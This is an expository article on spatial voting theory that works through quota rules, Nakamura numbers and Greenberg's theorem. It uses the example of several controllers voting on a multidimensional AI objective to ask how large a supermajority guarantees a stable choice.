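# How large a supermajority is needed for stable joint control of an AI whose objective has many dimensions

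## Voting on an objective: quotas, dimensions and the core

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Its spatial branch treats the options as points in a space, with a dimension for each independent aspect of the decision, such as each line of a budget. When several parties jointly control an AI system and vote on its objective, each independent way the objective can vary is a dimension. Voting works well with one dimension, but with two or more, some group large enough to win a vote may prefer a different objective to whichever one the parties adopt. Requiring more votes for a change makes such groups harder to assemble. Since an AI's objective may vary in many ways, the parties would like to know how many votes are enough.

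### The partners and their rule

Suppose three partners, A, B and C, own an AI system together. They disagree about how much weight the AI should give to speed over caution, and how much it should give to openness, meaning sharing its results with outsiders. Each weight runs from 0 to 1, so an objective is a pair of numbers. The pair (0, 0) stands for a cautious AI that shares nothing, and (1, 0) for a fast one that shares nothing. The *dimension* d is the number of independent directions in which the objective can vary, here two. If the partners also disagreed about how much the AI should protect its users' privacy, d would be three.

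The AI's n partners are its *controllers*, or voters. The AI has one objective at a time, the *status quo*, which stays in force until a vote replaces it. Under a *quota rule*, a change passes if at least q of the n controllers support it. With three controllers, a quota of two is simple majority rule and a quota of three is unanimity. Quotas normally range from simple majority to unanimity, because under a lower quota two separate groups could each pass a change the other opposed. *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* (Saari 1997) gives papal elections as a historical example. When a simple majority of cardinals was enough to elect a pope, the Church several times ended up with a pope and an antipope, and in 1179 the Third Lateran Council raised the quota to two thirds.

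A *winning coalition* is a group of voters that can pass a change by itself. With a quota of two, the partners have four of them: A and B, A and C, B and C, and all three together. *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals* (Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey, 2019) requires only that a winning coalition still wins when it gains members, and that the voters outside it cannot also win. Its definition therefore also covers voting rules that give some voters more weight than others.

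A voter's *ideal point* is the option they like best. Suppose A's is (0, 0), B's is (1, 0) and C's is (0, 1), so A wants caution and secrecy, B wants speed and C wants openness. Voters have *Euclidean preferences* if each prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal point in straight-line distance. For instance, C prefers (0.5, 0.5), which is about 0.71 from (0, 1), to (0, 0), which is 1 away. Euclidean preferences are a strong assumption because they imply that a partner dislikes a given step away from their ideal equally in speed and in openness, which will be true of few real partners.

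A voter has *convex preferences* if, whenever they prefer two options to a third, they also prefer every mixture of the two to the third. If A would accept either a little more speed or a little more openness in place of the status quo, A would also accept half of each. Convexity is a weaker requirement than Euclidean preferences, which are always convex because the options within a given distance of an ideal point form a disc, and a disc contains the line segment between any two of its points. A partner who would be content with full publication or with full secrecy, but who thinks that half-published results help rivals and inform nobody, does not have convex preferences.

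A *profile* is a list of every voter's preferences. Under Euclidean preferences, the voters' ideal points are enough to specify it, so the three points above form one profile, and moving B's ideal point to (0.8, 0) would give another. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three points it is the triangle they span.

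The *core* is the set of options that no winning coalition would unanimously replace with another option. If all three partners had the same ideal point, the core would be that point, because nobody could gain by leaving it. Once the AI has an objective in the core, no group with the power to change it would agree on a replacement. If the core is empty, then whatever the AI's objective is, some winning coalition has an alternative that all its members prefer.

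### One dimension

Suppose the partners agree about openness and vote on speed alone, and their ideal weights for speed are 0, 0.3 and 1. With a quota of two, no proposal can replace an objective of 0.3. The partners at 0 and 0.3 would vote against a move to 0.5, and the partners at 0.3 and 1 would vote against a move to 0.2.

The argument works for any odd number of voters. At least half of the other voters are on each side of the median voter or level with them. Any rival option lies on one side, so the median voter, anyone level with them and everyone on the other side prefer the median position, and together they are a majority. Duncan Black published this result in 1948, and he did not need exact distances. As Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) restate it in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative whenever preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning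 that each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their ideal on either side. The exact positions of the extreme voters do not matter either, so the partner at 1 could move to 0.4 and the outcome would still be 0.3.

A higher quota enlarges the core. Saari places eleven voters on a line, at the whole numbers from 1 to 11. With a quota of six, the core is the single point 6. With a quota of seven it is the interval from 5 to 7, with a quota of eight the interval from 4 to 8, and under unanimity the interval from 1 to 11. So on a line, simple majority rule is already stable, and raising the quota only protects more of the options that might be in force.

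### Two dimensions

The partners now vote on speed and openness together, with a quota of two and the same ideal points as before. Three of the possible objectives are enough to cause a problem. The table gives the distance from each partner's ideal point to each of these three objectives, and partners prefer smaller distances.

| Partner and ideal point | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
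| A, at (0, 0) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| B, at (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| C, at (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 1.12 |

Suppose the AI starts with A's favourite, (0, 0). B and C both prefer (0.5, 0.5) and vote it in. A and B then replace it with (0.5, 0), which keeps the same speed but has no openness, because both prefer it. But A and C both prefer (0, 0) to (0.5, 0), so a third vote returns the AI to its starting objective. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when majority voting has no core, longer chains of votes can lead from any objective to any other.

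The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century without using geometry. In the version given in Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015), one voter ranks three options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three voters then prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. The rows of the table follow the same pattern. A ranks (0, 0) first, then (0.5, 0), then (0.5, 0.5), and B and C follow the same sequence from different starting points. Each partner's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Miller adds that a cycle always requires at least three different majorities with no member common to all of them. Here they are B and C, A and B, and A and C.

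Replacing the partners' three objectives with a fair compromise doesn't help. The centre of the triangle, at about (0.33, 0.33), seems the natural candidate, but A and B both prefer (0.33, 0), the point straight below it on the line between their own ideal points. Showing that no objective is stable requires a way to test every point at once.

### The core as an overlap of convex hulls

Under Euclidean preferences, the core is the intersection of the convex hulls of all winning coalitions, where a coalition's hull is the convex hull of its members' ideal points. If an option lies outside a coalition's hull, moving it to the nearest point of the hull brings it closer to every member's ideal point, so the whole coalition supports the move. If the option lies inside the hull, no move can benefit every member. The members who gain from a move all have ideal points on the new option's side of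 the line (in higher dimensions, the plane) halfway between the old option and the new one. If every member gained, the whole hull would lie on that side, and the old option would be outside it. A winning coalition therefore agrees to replace an option exactly when the option is outside its hull, and the core consists of the options that no winning coalition agrees to replace.

By this test, the core is empty for the three partners because no point lies in the hulls of all three pairs. The hull of A and B is the side of the triangle where openness is 0, and the hull of A and C is the side where speed is 0. These two sides meet only at (0, 0), which is not on the side between B and C, where speed and openness add up to 1. The core is also empty for any other three ideal points that do not lie on one line, since they form a triangle and no point lies on all three sides of a triangle.

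The core can contain a point even when the objective has two dimensions. Suppose a fourth partner, D, joins with the ideal point (1, 1), and the quota is three. The four ideal points are now the corners of a square, and the hull of each coalition of three is the half of the square on one side of a diagonal. The four halves share only the centre, (0.5, 0.5), so that objective is stable although it is no partner's favourite.

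Stability is a weaker property than beating every alternative, as the example of the four partners shows. If the objective in force is (0.5, 0.4), A and B prefer it to the centre while C and D prefer the centre, so a direct vote for the centre falls one vote short. The partners can still reach the centre in two steps. A, C and D all prefer (0.45, 0.45) to (0.5, 0.4), and B, C and D all prefer the centre to (0.45, 0.45). Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, prove that such a path exists from every starting point when an even number of voters, at least four, decide by simple majority and the core is a single point inside the space. The result assumes Euclidean preferences and some mild conditions on where the ideal points lie. Whether voters would find such a path depends on who makes the proposals.

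The hull test takes a lot of work when there are many controllers. With fifteen controllers and a quota of ten, there are 3,003 coalitions of exactly ten members, each with its own hull (larger coalitions have larger hulls and add nothing to the test). A single coalition with a better proposal puts an objective outside the core, so showing that an objective is inside requires ruling out every coalition. Martin and colleagues cite a proof that in high dimensions no fast general method for this exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Controllers whose objective has many dimensions might therefore have a stable choice but be unable to verify it.

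The test also relies on distances. For any smooth, strictly convex preferences, Saari proves a similar test that doesn't use distances, in which an option is in the core unless some q voters would all gain from the same small step away from it.

### More dimensions, higher quotas

The hulls make it fairly clear why extra dimensions can leave the core empty. Any two majorities have a member in common, so their hulls overlap. On a line, this guarantees a point common to all the hulls, because intervals that overlap two by two always share a point. In a plane it does not, as the sides of the triangle show, and every further dimension gives the ideal points more room to spread out. Saari's remedy is to raise the quota, which puts more voters into each winning coalition and so makes the hulls bigger. At the highest quota, unanimity, the only winning coalition is the whole group. The core is then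 the hull of all ideal points, which is never empty and, for A, B and C, is the entire triangle.

Three partners have no option between a quota of two, which leaves the core empty, and a quota of three, which lets each of them block any change. Larger groups have more options. *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice* (Grofman and Feld, 1992) draws the triangle for a larger group whose members sit at or beyond its three corners. If six controllers sit at the corners, two at each, a quota of four lets the pairs at any two corners win together. The relevant hulls are again the three sides, so the core is empty. With a quota of five, every winning coalition has a member at each corner, so every hull is the full triangle and every point in it is stable. No controller can block a change alone under this quota, but any two can.

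Six controllers might have other ideal points, and partners who write a voting rule for an AI cannot know what they will later disagree about. The safest rule would have a non-empty core for every profile. In two dimensions, any quota above two thirds of the votes has that property, a result Grofman and Feld credit to the economist Joseph Greenberg. How high must the quota be with ten dimensions, or a thousand, and does it approach unanimity as dimensions are added?

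## The Nakamura number: how many options a voting rule can handle

The question is easier when the controllers choose from a finite list. Suppose they have drafted several constitutions, which are written statements of the principles the AI should follow, and will adopt one. The constitutions need not be points in a space, and each controller may rank them in any order. Whether stability is guaranteed depends only on how many constitutions are on the list and which groups of controllers can win a vote. In 1979 Kenjiro Nakamura, a game theorist at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proved that each voting rule has a number that limits how long the list can be before stability may fail.

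### Coalitions with no common member

The *Nakamura number* of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member common to all of them. For the three partners with a quota of two, it is 3, because any two winning coalitions share a partner but no partner belongs to all three pairs. If some controller has a veto, that controller belongs to every winning coalition, so the number is infinite by convention.

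With five controllers, 1 to 5, and a quota of three, any two winning coalitions share a member, because they have at least six places between them and there are only five controllers to fill them. Three winning coalitions need not have a member common to all of them. Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, give the example of {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. The first two share only controller 3, who is not in the third, so the Nakamura number is 3.

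With a quota of four out of five, each winning coalition leaves out at most one controller. Any four winning coalitions therefore leave out at most four controllers, so at least one controller belongs to all four. The five coalitions of four have no member in common, so the Nakamura number is 5. Kumabe and Mihara (2007), in *Computability of simple games*, use the same kind of rule, which requires all but one of k voters, to show that a voting rule can have any Nakamura number from 2 upwards.

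The lowest possible Nakamura number is 2. Rules with a quota of half the votes or less have this number, because two separate groups can both win. Even a choice between two constitutions is unsafe under these rules, since each group can keep reversing the other's change.

When each of n controllers has one vote and a decision needs q votes, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up to a whole number. The smallest winning coalitions have q members and leave out n − q controllers. Several coalitions have no common member exactly when every controller is missing from at least one of them. Since k winning coalitions can leave out at most k × (n − q) controllers, k must be at least n/(n − q). That many, rounded up, is also enough. If the controllers are divided into that many groups of at most n − q, the coalitions formed by taking everyone outside each group have no common member. The Nakamura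 number is therefore 3 for three of five (5/2, rounded up) and 5 for four of five (5/1).

Simple majority rule has a Nakamura number of 3 for almost every size of group. A majority of seven controllers can leave out three, so two majorities cannot leave out everybody but three can. A majority of six can leave out two, and three majorities are again just enough. Four controllers are an exception because a majority of four is three. Each winning coalition then leaves out only one controller, and the number is 4. Simple majority among four controllers is really a three-quarters rule. (Two controllers are an exception too, since a majority of two is both of them and each has a veto.)

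### Nakamura's theorem

The theorem makes the very weak assumption that each controller's preferences are *acyclic*, meaning that no chain of options, each preferred to the one before, leads back to its start. A controller with acyclic preferences may prefer X to Y and Y to Z but have no preference between X and Z, for instance because the differences are hard to judge. Kumabe and Mihara (2011), in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, explain that theorists rarely assume less because acyclicity is necessary and sufficient for every finite list of options to include one to which the person prefers no other.

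Nakamura's theorem covers any voting rule and a finite list of m options. The core is non-empty for every profile of acyclic preferences exactly when m is smaller than the rule's Nakamura number. Five controllers are therefore guaranteed a stable choice between two constitutions if the quota is three, and among up to four if the quota is four. *On the existence of the core of a characteristic function game* (Ishikawa and Nakamura, 1979) extended the method of proof from voting rules to a wider class of games.

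The list has to be finite because an endless list may have no stable option, even if all controllers agree. If they all consider each option worse than the next, they will unanimously replace whichever option they have.

To see why a short list is safe, suppose the core were empty. Each option on the list would then have a replacement that all members of some winning coalition prefer. Because the list is finite, repeatedly moving from an option to its replacement must eventually lead back to an earlier option, forming a cycle of at most m options. Each step requires only one winning coalition, so the cycle involves at most m of them. If m is smaller than the Nakamura number, those coalitions have a common member. That controller prefers every option in the cycle to the one before it, which contradicts the assumption that everybody's preferences are acyclic.

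The three coalitions of Freixas and Kurz illustrate why a longer list is unsafe. Suppose there are three constitutions, X, Y and Z, and that {1, 2, 3} prefer X to Y, {3, 4, 5} prefer Y to Z, and {1, 2, 4, 5} prefer Z to X. No controller belongs to all three coalitions, so none needs cyclic preferences. Each of the five has to hold only two of the three preferences, and any two of those preferences fit into an ordinary ranking.

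| Controllers | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Z, X, Y |
| 3 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 and 5 | Y, Z, X |

The five controllers are divided among the rankings in Condorcet's cycle, so whichever constitution is in force, at least three of them want to replace it with the same alternative.

The construction works for any rule whose Nakamura number is no larger than m. It starts with a set of coalitions that have no common member, arranges the same number of options in a ring, and assigns each step of the ring to a different coalition. Every controller is missing from at least one coalition, so each controller opposes the step of one such coalition and supports all the others. Every step then has the support of its whole coalition, which completes the cycle. *Power structure and cardinality restrictions for Paretian social choice rules* (Packel, 1980) does this with complete, consistent rankings,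 which is possible because a ring with one step removed is a chain from best to worst. Any further options go at the bottom of every controller's ranking, where they cannot beat the options in the ring. Requiring each controller to submit a complete, consistent ranking would therefore not remove the instability.

### From the length of the list to the quota

For equal votes, the theorem turns into a simple quota. The number of options m has to be smaller than n/(n − q), and rearranging this gives

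q/n > (m − 1)/m.

A stable choice from m options is guaranteed exactly when a change needs more than (m − 1)/m of the votes.

This also follows from counting the supporters of each step in a cycle. A cycle of m options has m steps, and a controller with acyclic preferences can support at most m − 1 of them, so the average step has the support of at most (m − 1)/m of the controllers. At least one step has no more support than the average. If the quota is above (m − 1)/m, that step fails and the cycle breaks. Shorter cycles break at lower quotas. In a cycle of three, each controller can support at most two steps, so any quota above two-thirds breaks it.

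The quota result is older than Nakamura's theorem. Freixas and Kurz credit the formula for equal votes to Ferejohn and Grether's *On a class of rational social decision procedures* (1974) and to Bezalel Peleg, who published it in 1978. Nakamura added a condition that applies to every voting rule, including rules with unequal votes.

A shortlist of three candidate constitutions therefore needs a quota of more than two thirds, or 67 votes among 100 controllers, and a shortlist of ten needs more than 90%, or 91 votes. To see why 90 votes would not be enough for ten constitutions, suppose the controllers form ten groups of ten, and all groups rank the constitutions in the same circular order, each starting from a different one. Then 90 controllers prefer the first constitution to the second, 90 prefer the second to the third, and so on, until 90 prefer the tenth to the first. With a quota of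 90, the controllers could therefore always vote to replace the AI's current constitution with another on the shortlist.

In smaller groups, rounding matters a good deal. The table applies the formula to twelve controllers.

| Quota | Controllers a winning coalition can leave out | Nakamura number | Longest list with a guaranteed stable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
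| 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 11 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| 12 | 0 | infinite | any finite list |

Raising the quota from seven to eight does not increase the number of options the rule can handle, but raising it from ten to eleven more than doubles that number. Packel gives a direct formula for the last column: (n − 1)/(n − q), rounded down.

The table also shows that no quota short of unanimity guarantees a stable choice from a list of twelve. Nor does any other rule without a veto player, even if the votes are unequal. Without a veto player, every controller is missing from some winning coalition. Taking one such coalition for each of the n controllers gives at most n coalitions with no common member, so the Nakamura number cannot exceed n. Packel concludes that when there are at least as many options as voters, a stable choice is guaranteed only if some voter belongs to every coalition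 that can block an option. Three partners who want the guarantee for three constitutions must therefore give at least one of them a veto, and if their votes are equal, they all have one. A short list of options can thus force a small group into unanimity, regardless of the number of dimensions.

These results are for the worst possible combination of rankings. Controllers with similar rankings may find a stable constitution by simple majority, however many constitutions are on the list. Constitutions that nobody wants also do little harm. If all controllers have consistent rankings and all place one constitution below another on the list, removing the lower one cannot make a stable choice unstable. But the controllers have to write the voting rule before they know the rankings, and a quota of (m − 1)/m protects them from instability whatever those rankings are.

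### Which option is stable

The theorem also holds under a weaker assumption than Nakamura's. Kumabe and Mihara (2011) let individual preferences contain cycles and require only that each voter has some option on the list to which they prefer no other. The condition for a guaranteed stable choice is still that m is smaller than the Nakamura number.

When votes are equal, counting first choices is enough to explain their result and to find a stable constitution. If 100 controllers each name a favourite among three constitutions, at least one constitution is the favourite of 34 or more. Those 34 will never vote to replace it, so at most 66 controllers can support a change, one short of the 67 required. In general, with n controllers and m options, the most common favourite has at least n/m supporters, and if the quota is above (m − 1)/m of the votes, it cannot be replaced without some of their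 votes.

However, this kind of stability is a poor sign of support. With ten constitutions and a quota of 91, ten controllers can keep their favourite in force even if the other 90 rank it last. The ten groups of ten are an extreme case. At a quota of 90, none of their constitutions is stable, because 90 controllers would vote to replace each one. At a quota of 91, all ten are stable, because no proposal gets more than 90 votes, even though the controllers disagree just as much as before.

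### Deadlock

The ten groups are deadlocked because, for any two of the constitutions, neither the controllers who prefer one nor those who prefer the other can win a vote. Kumabe and Mihara (2008), in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games*, prove that with finitely many voters and no veto player, the Nakamura number can exceed 3 only if deadlock is possible, meaning that the voters can split into two sides that are both unable to win.

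To prove this, suppose that one side wins in every split. Take two different winning coalitions that each need all their members to win. (There must be at least two, because if there were only one, all its members would have vetoes.) The controllers who belong to both coalitions are only a part of each, so they cannot win by themselves. By assumption, everybody else together can. No controller belongs to both coalitions and this third group, so the Nakamura number is at most 3.

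A voting rule can guarantee a choice from three options only if its Nakamura number is at least 4. Controllers who want that guarantee without giving anyone a veto must therefore accept that some votes will end without a decision. Five controllers with a quota of three can always decide between two constitutions if nobody abstains, but their votes may cycle if there are three. With a quota of four, they can choose from up to four constitutions without risking a cycle, but if they split three to two over a pair, neither side has enough votes.

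A deadlock leaves the status quo in place. If three of the five controllers prefer constitution X and two prefer Y, the AI keeps whichever of the two it already has, because the rule ranks neither above the other. If the AI has no constitution yet, the controllers need some other way to pick the first one, and that choice may matter more than any later vote.

A higher quota allows more splits to end in deadlock. With 100 controllers and a quota of 67, neither side can win if the smaller one has at least 34 members. With a quota of 91, ten members are enough. The converse of the theorem is false, though, because a group can have deadlocks without having a Nakamura number above 3. Six controllers under simple majority rule can tie three to three, yet their Nakamura number is still 3.

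### When the list is very long

With convex preferences, the partners choosing speed and openness need a much smaller majority than the finite-list quota. If each weight could take only the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, there would be 121 possible objectives, and the finite-list quota for a guaranteed stable choice would be more than 120/121 of the votes, or about 99.2%. Finer steps would bring it closer to unanimity. But when the weights can take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the list infinite, any quota above two thirds is enough, by Greenberg's result from the previous section. Saari (2014), in *Unifying voting theory from Nakamura’s to Greenberg’s theorems*, offers a common explanation for the two results. The quotas differ so much because Nakamura's theorem allows controllers to rank the options in any order, whereas Greenberg's assumes convex preferences, which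 rule out most of those orders.

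## Greenberg's theorem and the argument for near-unanimity

With convex preferences, the quota that controllers need depends on the number of dimensions and no longer on the number of possible objectives. *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979) proves that, with d dimensions, a quota rule guarantees a stable choice exactly when a change needs more than d/(d+1) of the votes. The quota must be more than two thirds in two dimensions, more than 10/11 (about 91%) in ten, and more than 1,000/1,001 (about 99.9%) in a thousand. It therefore approaches unanimity as dimensions are added, if controllers want a guarantee that covers every possible disagreement.

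### The exact statement

Suppose n controllers choose from a compact, convex set of objectives with d dimensions. The core is non-empty for every profile of continuous, convex preferences if and only if

q > nd/(d + 1).

(In Greenberg's own notation, d is the quota and m is the dimension, which can confuse anyone who compares the two versions.)

A set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members. For example, if a convex set of possible AI objectives contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), it also contains (0.5, 0.5). A set is *compact* if it is bounded and includes its boundary. The square of speed and openness weights from 0 to 1 is convex and compact. Preferences are *continuous* if a controller who prefers one option to another still prefers it after any small enough change in either.

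Compactness and continuity exclude cases in which there is always a slightly better option. Without compactness, the AI's speed could take any value below 1 but not 1 itself, and three partners who all wanted as much speed as possible would always prefer a slightly higher value. Without continuity, the same could happen even if a speed of 1 were available, because the partners might like every other increase in speed but strongly dislike that exact value. The partners agree in both cases, so no quota would produce a stable choice.

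The convexity of preferences matters much more. Suppose the ten groups of ten controllers from the previous section are choosing only a speed. They rank ten particular speeds in the same circular order, with each group starting from a different one, and everyone considers any speed in between worse than the nearest of the ten. These preferences are not convex. If the AI's speed is one of the ten, 90 controllers prefer the same alternative, and if it is in between, all 100 prefer the nearest of the ten. A quota of 90 therefore leaves no speed stable, whereas 51 votes would be enough in one dimension if preferences were convex.

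### Why a quota above the threshold is enough

For Euclidean preferences, the core is the overlap of the winning coalitions' convex hulls, so the proof must show that these hulls all share a point. Eduard Helly's theorem, published in 1923, lets us check only a few hulls at a time. If every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions have a point in common, then all of them do. Checking pairs is enough on a line, but a plane requires checking triples, as the sides of the partners' triangle showed.

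The proof for four sets in a plane is short. Suppose any three of the sets share a point, and choose four such points, so that point 1 is in every set except perhaps set 1, point 2 is in every set except perhaps set 2, and so on. Four points in a plane can be arranged in two ways:

- One of them, say point 4, lies in the triangle spanned by the others. Points 1, 2 and 3 all belong to set 4, and because set 4 is convex, it contains their whole triangle, including point 4. Point 4 is then in all four sets.
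- The points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. If one diagonal joins points 1 and 3, both of its ends are in sets 2 and 4, so the whole diagonal is too. The other diagonal joins points 2 and 4 and lies in sets 1 and 3. The crossing point is in all four sets.

The same reasoning works if the points lie on a line or coincide. The result extends to larger collections by adding one set at a time. In d dimensions, the proof uses d + 2 points, which can always be divided into two groups whose convex hulls intersect.

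To apply Helly's theorem to voting, count the absent controllers. A winning coalition leaves out at most n − q of them, so d + 1 winning coalitions leave out at most (d + 1)(n − q) between them. If this number is smaller than n, at least one controller belongs to all d + 1 coalitions, and that controller's ideal point is in all d + 1 hulls. The condition

(d + 1)(n − q) < n

is Greenberg's inequality in another form. Whenever it holds, every d + 1 hulls share a point, so by Helly's theorem all the hulls do, and that point is in the core. It is also an objective the AI can actually have, because the hull of points in a convex set never leaves the set.

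Suppose five controllers have ideal points at the corners of a regular pentagon, numbered 1 to 5 in order around it. With a quota of four, each coalition of four leaves out one corner, and the convex hull of its members' ideal points is the pentagon without the triangle at that corner. Any three of these coalitions have at least two controllers in common. The five hulls overlap in the small pentagon enclosed by the diagonals, and every objective in it is stable, although none is any controller's ideal point. With a quota of three, the hull of controllers 1, 2 and 3 meets the hull of 3, 4 and 5 only at corner 3, which is outside the hull of 5, 1 and 2, so the core is empty.

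### The general proof

The test with hulls of ideal points relies on distances, so it does not apply to most convex preferences, which are not Euclidean. The general proof also uses a shared voter but derives the contradiction differently. It follows the pattern of a proof in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (Crès and Tvede, 2025) of a related theorem about simple majority rule.

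One objective is a *replacement* for another if every member of some winning coalition prefers it. If the core were empty, every objective would have a replacement. Because preferences are continuous, a replacement for one objective is also a replacement for every objective close enough to it. We could therefore assign each objective a mixture of its own replacements that changes continuously with the objective. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a compact, convex set to itself leaves at least one point fixed, so some objective x would be a mixture of its own replacements.

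That mixture may involve many replacements, but d + 1 are always enough. In a plane, every point of a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners, and Carathéodory's theorem extends this to d dimensions. Each of the d + 1 replacements has the support of a winning coalition. If the quota is above Greenberg's threshold, some controller belongs to all of these coalitions and so prefers all d + 1 replacements to x. Since the controller's preferences are convex, the controller must also prefer their mixture to x, which is impossible because the mixture is x.

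The example of the three partners shows how the proof fails when the quota is too low. With a quota of two, the centre of their triangle has three replacements. A and B support (0.33, 0), A and C support (0, 0.33), and B and C support (0.5, 0.5). The centre is a weighted average of these points, with weights of a quarter, a quarter and a half, so its replacements surround it. This produces no contradiction, because no partner belongs to all three pairs.

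*Balancedness, nonemptiness of the core and the existence of a majority equilibrium* (1984) reaches the same result by another route. It treats the vote as a cooperative game and proves that the game is *balanced*, which means roughly that the controllers could not gain by dividing their time among several coalitions instead of acting as one group. Every balanced game has a non-empty core.

### Why a lower quota can fail

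Proving that no lower quota is safe requires only one example, for each number of dimensions, of preferences that leave no stable outcome. Suppose 100 controllers must set three weights, for speed, openness and privacy. They form four camps of 25, and the members of each camp share an ideal point.

| Camp | Speed | Openness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
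| Openness | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a quota of 75, any three camps can pass a change. If the AI's objective gives any weight to privacy, the other three camps will vote to set that weight to zero, since this brings the objective closer to each of their ideal points. The same applies to any weight on speed or openness. That leaves only (0, 0, 0), the caution camp's ideal point. But the speed, openness and privacy camps all prefer (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), which is about 0.82 from each of their ideal points, while (0, 0, 0) is 1 away. Together they have 75 votes, so (0, 0, 0) is not stable either.

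Raising the quota by one vote, to 76, makes every objective in the tetrahedron that the four points span stable, because every winning coalition must then include members from all four camps.

A *simplex* is the d-dimensional figure with d + 1 corners, such as a triangle in two dimensions or a tetrahedron in three. The example works in any number of dimensions, with one camp at zero and one camp for each weight. It also works when the camps cannot be exactly equal. If q is at most nd/(d+1), then n − q is at least n/(d+1), and the controllers can form d + 1 camps of at most n − q members each. The controllers outside any one camp then form a winning coalition, whose hull lies in the face of the simplex opposite that camp's corner. A point on the face opposite a corner has no share of that corner, so a point on every face would have no share of any corner. No such point exists, because every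 point of a simplex is a mixture of its corners.

The argument works for any convex set of possible objectives with d dimensions, not only a cube, because every such set contains a small simplex. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, uses the same arrangement of camps to explain the two-thirds threshold in a plane and then extends it to the tetrahedron.

All the controllers in these examples have Euclidean preferences, so assuming Euclidean preferences doesn't reduce the quota, though it does make the proof of stability easier.

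### How many votes this means

Votes come in whole numbers, so the lowest safe quota is the first whole number above nd/(d+1).

| Dimensions | Share that the quota must exceed | 5 controllers | 12 controllers | 100 controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 7 | 51 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 4 | 9 | 67 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4 | 10 | 76 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 5 | 10 | 81 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 5 | 11 | 91 |
| 99 | 99/100 | 5 | 12 | 100 |

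The first few dimensions raise the required majority the most. With 100 controllers, going from one dimension to two adds 16 votes to the requirement, while going from nine to 99 adds only nine. In a small group, an extra dimension may add no votes because of rounding. For example, five controllers need four votes for either two or three dimensions.

The quota has to be *more* than d/(d+1), and it is easy to get this wrong when drafting a charter. Suppose 99 controllers vote on two weights, and their charter requires "at least two thirds", or 66 votes, for a change. If 33 controllers sit at each corner of a triangle, any two camps have exactly 66 votes, and the core is empty. "More than two thirds" requires 67 votes and is safe. With 100 controllers, both wordings require 67, because two thirds of 100 is not a whole number. In two dimensions, the wording matters only if the number of controllers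 is divisible by three, and in d dimensions only if it is divisible by d + 1. Miller's formal statement of the theorem has the strict inequality, but he remarks informally that in three dimensions a core is not assured until the quota is three quarters of the votes. The four camps of 25 show that exactly three quarters is still too low.

### When only unanimity is left

A quota of n − 1 lets the controllers overrule any single member. It guarantees a stable choice only if n − 1 is greater than nd/(d+1), which simplifies to d < n − 1. Once the number of dimensions reaches n − 1, only unanimity guarantees a stable choice. That happens at two dimensions for three controllers, four dimensions for five controllers, and 99 dimensions for 100 controllers.

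A simplex with n corners fits in n − 1 dimensions, so each of the n controllers can favor a different corner. If any n − 1 controllers can outvote the remaining one, every objective loses to some alternative.

Dividing a fixed resource has this structure. Crès and Tvede introduce the problem with people who vote on how to divide a cake, and they describe Greenberg's theorem as an elaboration of that problem. Suppose the controllers must divide the AI's working time among themselves, and each cares only about their own share. Because the shares must add up to the whole, n controllers have n − 1 independent shares to set. Whatever the division, at least one controller has some time, and the other n − 1 can take it and split it among themselves. They all gain, so any quota below n leaves the core empty. These preferences are convex and ordinary, since each controller only has to want more of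 the AI's time.

After this point, further dimensions do not raise the required quota, because it cannot exceed unanimity. Five controllers who disagree on a thousand dimensions need the same five votes as five who disagree on four. Whether an AI's objective has ten dimensions or a million therefore makes no difference to the guarantee for small groups, but the number of dimensions matters considerably for very large ones. With 10,000 controllers, ten dimensions require 9,091 votes, so 910 controllers can block a change, while a thousand dimensions require 9,991 votes, so any ten can.

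### Any voting rule

Both halves of the theorem depend on whether every d + 1 winning coalitions share a voter. For a rule without a veto player, this is the same as asking whether the Nakamura number is at least d + 2. The general condition is therefore that a rule without a veto player has a core for every profile exactly when

d ≤ Nakamura number − 2.

*Social Equilibrium and Cycles on Compact Sets* (Schofield 1984) proves that a stable choice exists whenever this condition holds and preferences are convex. *Stable voting procedures for committees in economic environments* (Keiding and Peleg 2001) states both this result and its converse. *Existence of a multicameral core* (Humphreys 2007) adds, in its review of the literature, that voting cycles are possible above the limit even if all preferences are strictly convex, and credits this to a textbook by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks.

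The proof that the condition is necessary again uses a simplex. If the Nakamura number is d + 1 or less, some set of at most d + 1 winning coalitions has no common member. We can match these coalitions with the corners of a simplex that has one corner per coalition, and put every controller at a corner whose coalition they do not belong to. Such a corner exists because no controller belongs to all the coalitions. No coalition then has a member at its own corner, so each coalition's hull lies in the face opposite its corner, and these faces have no point in common.

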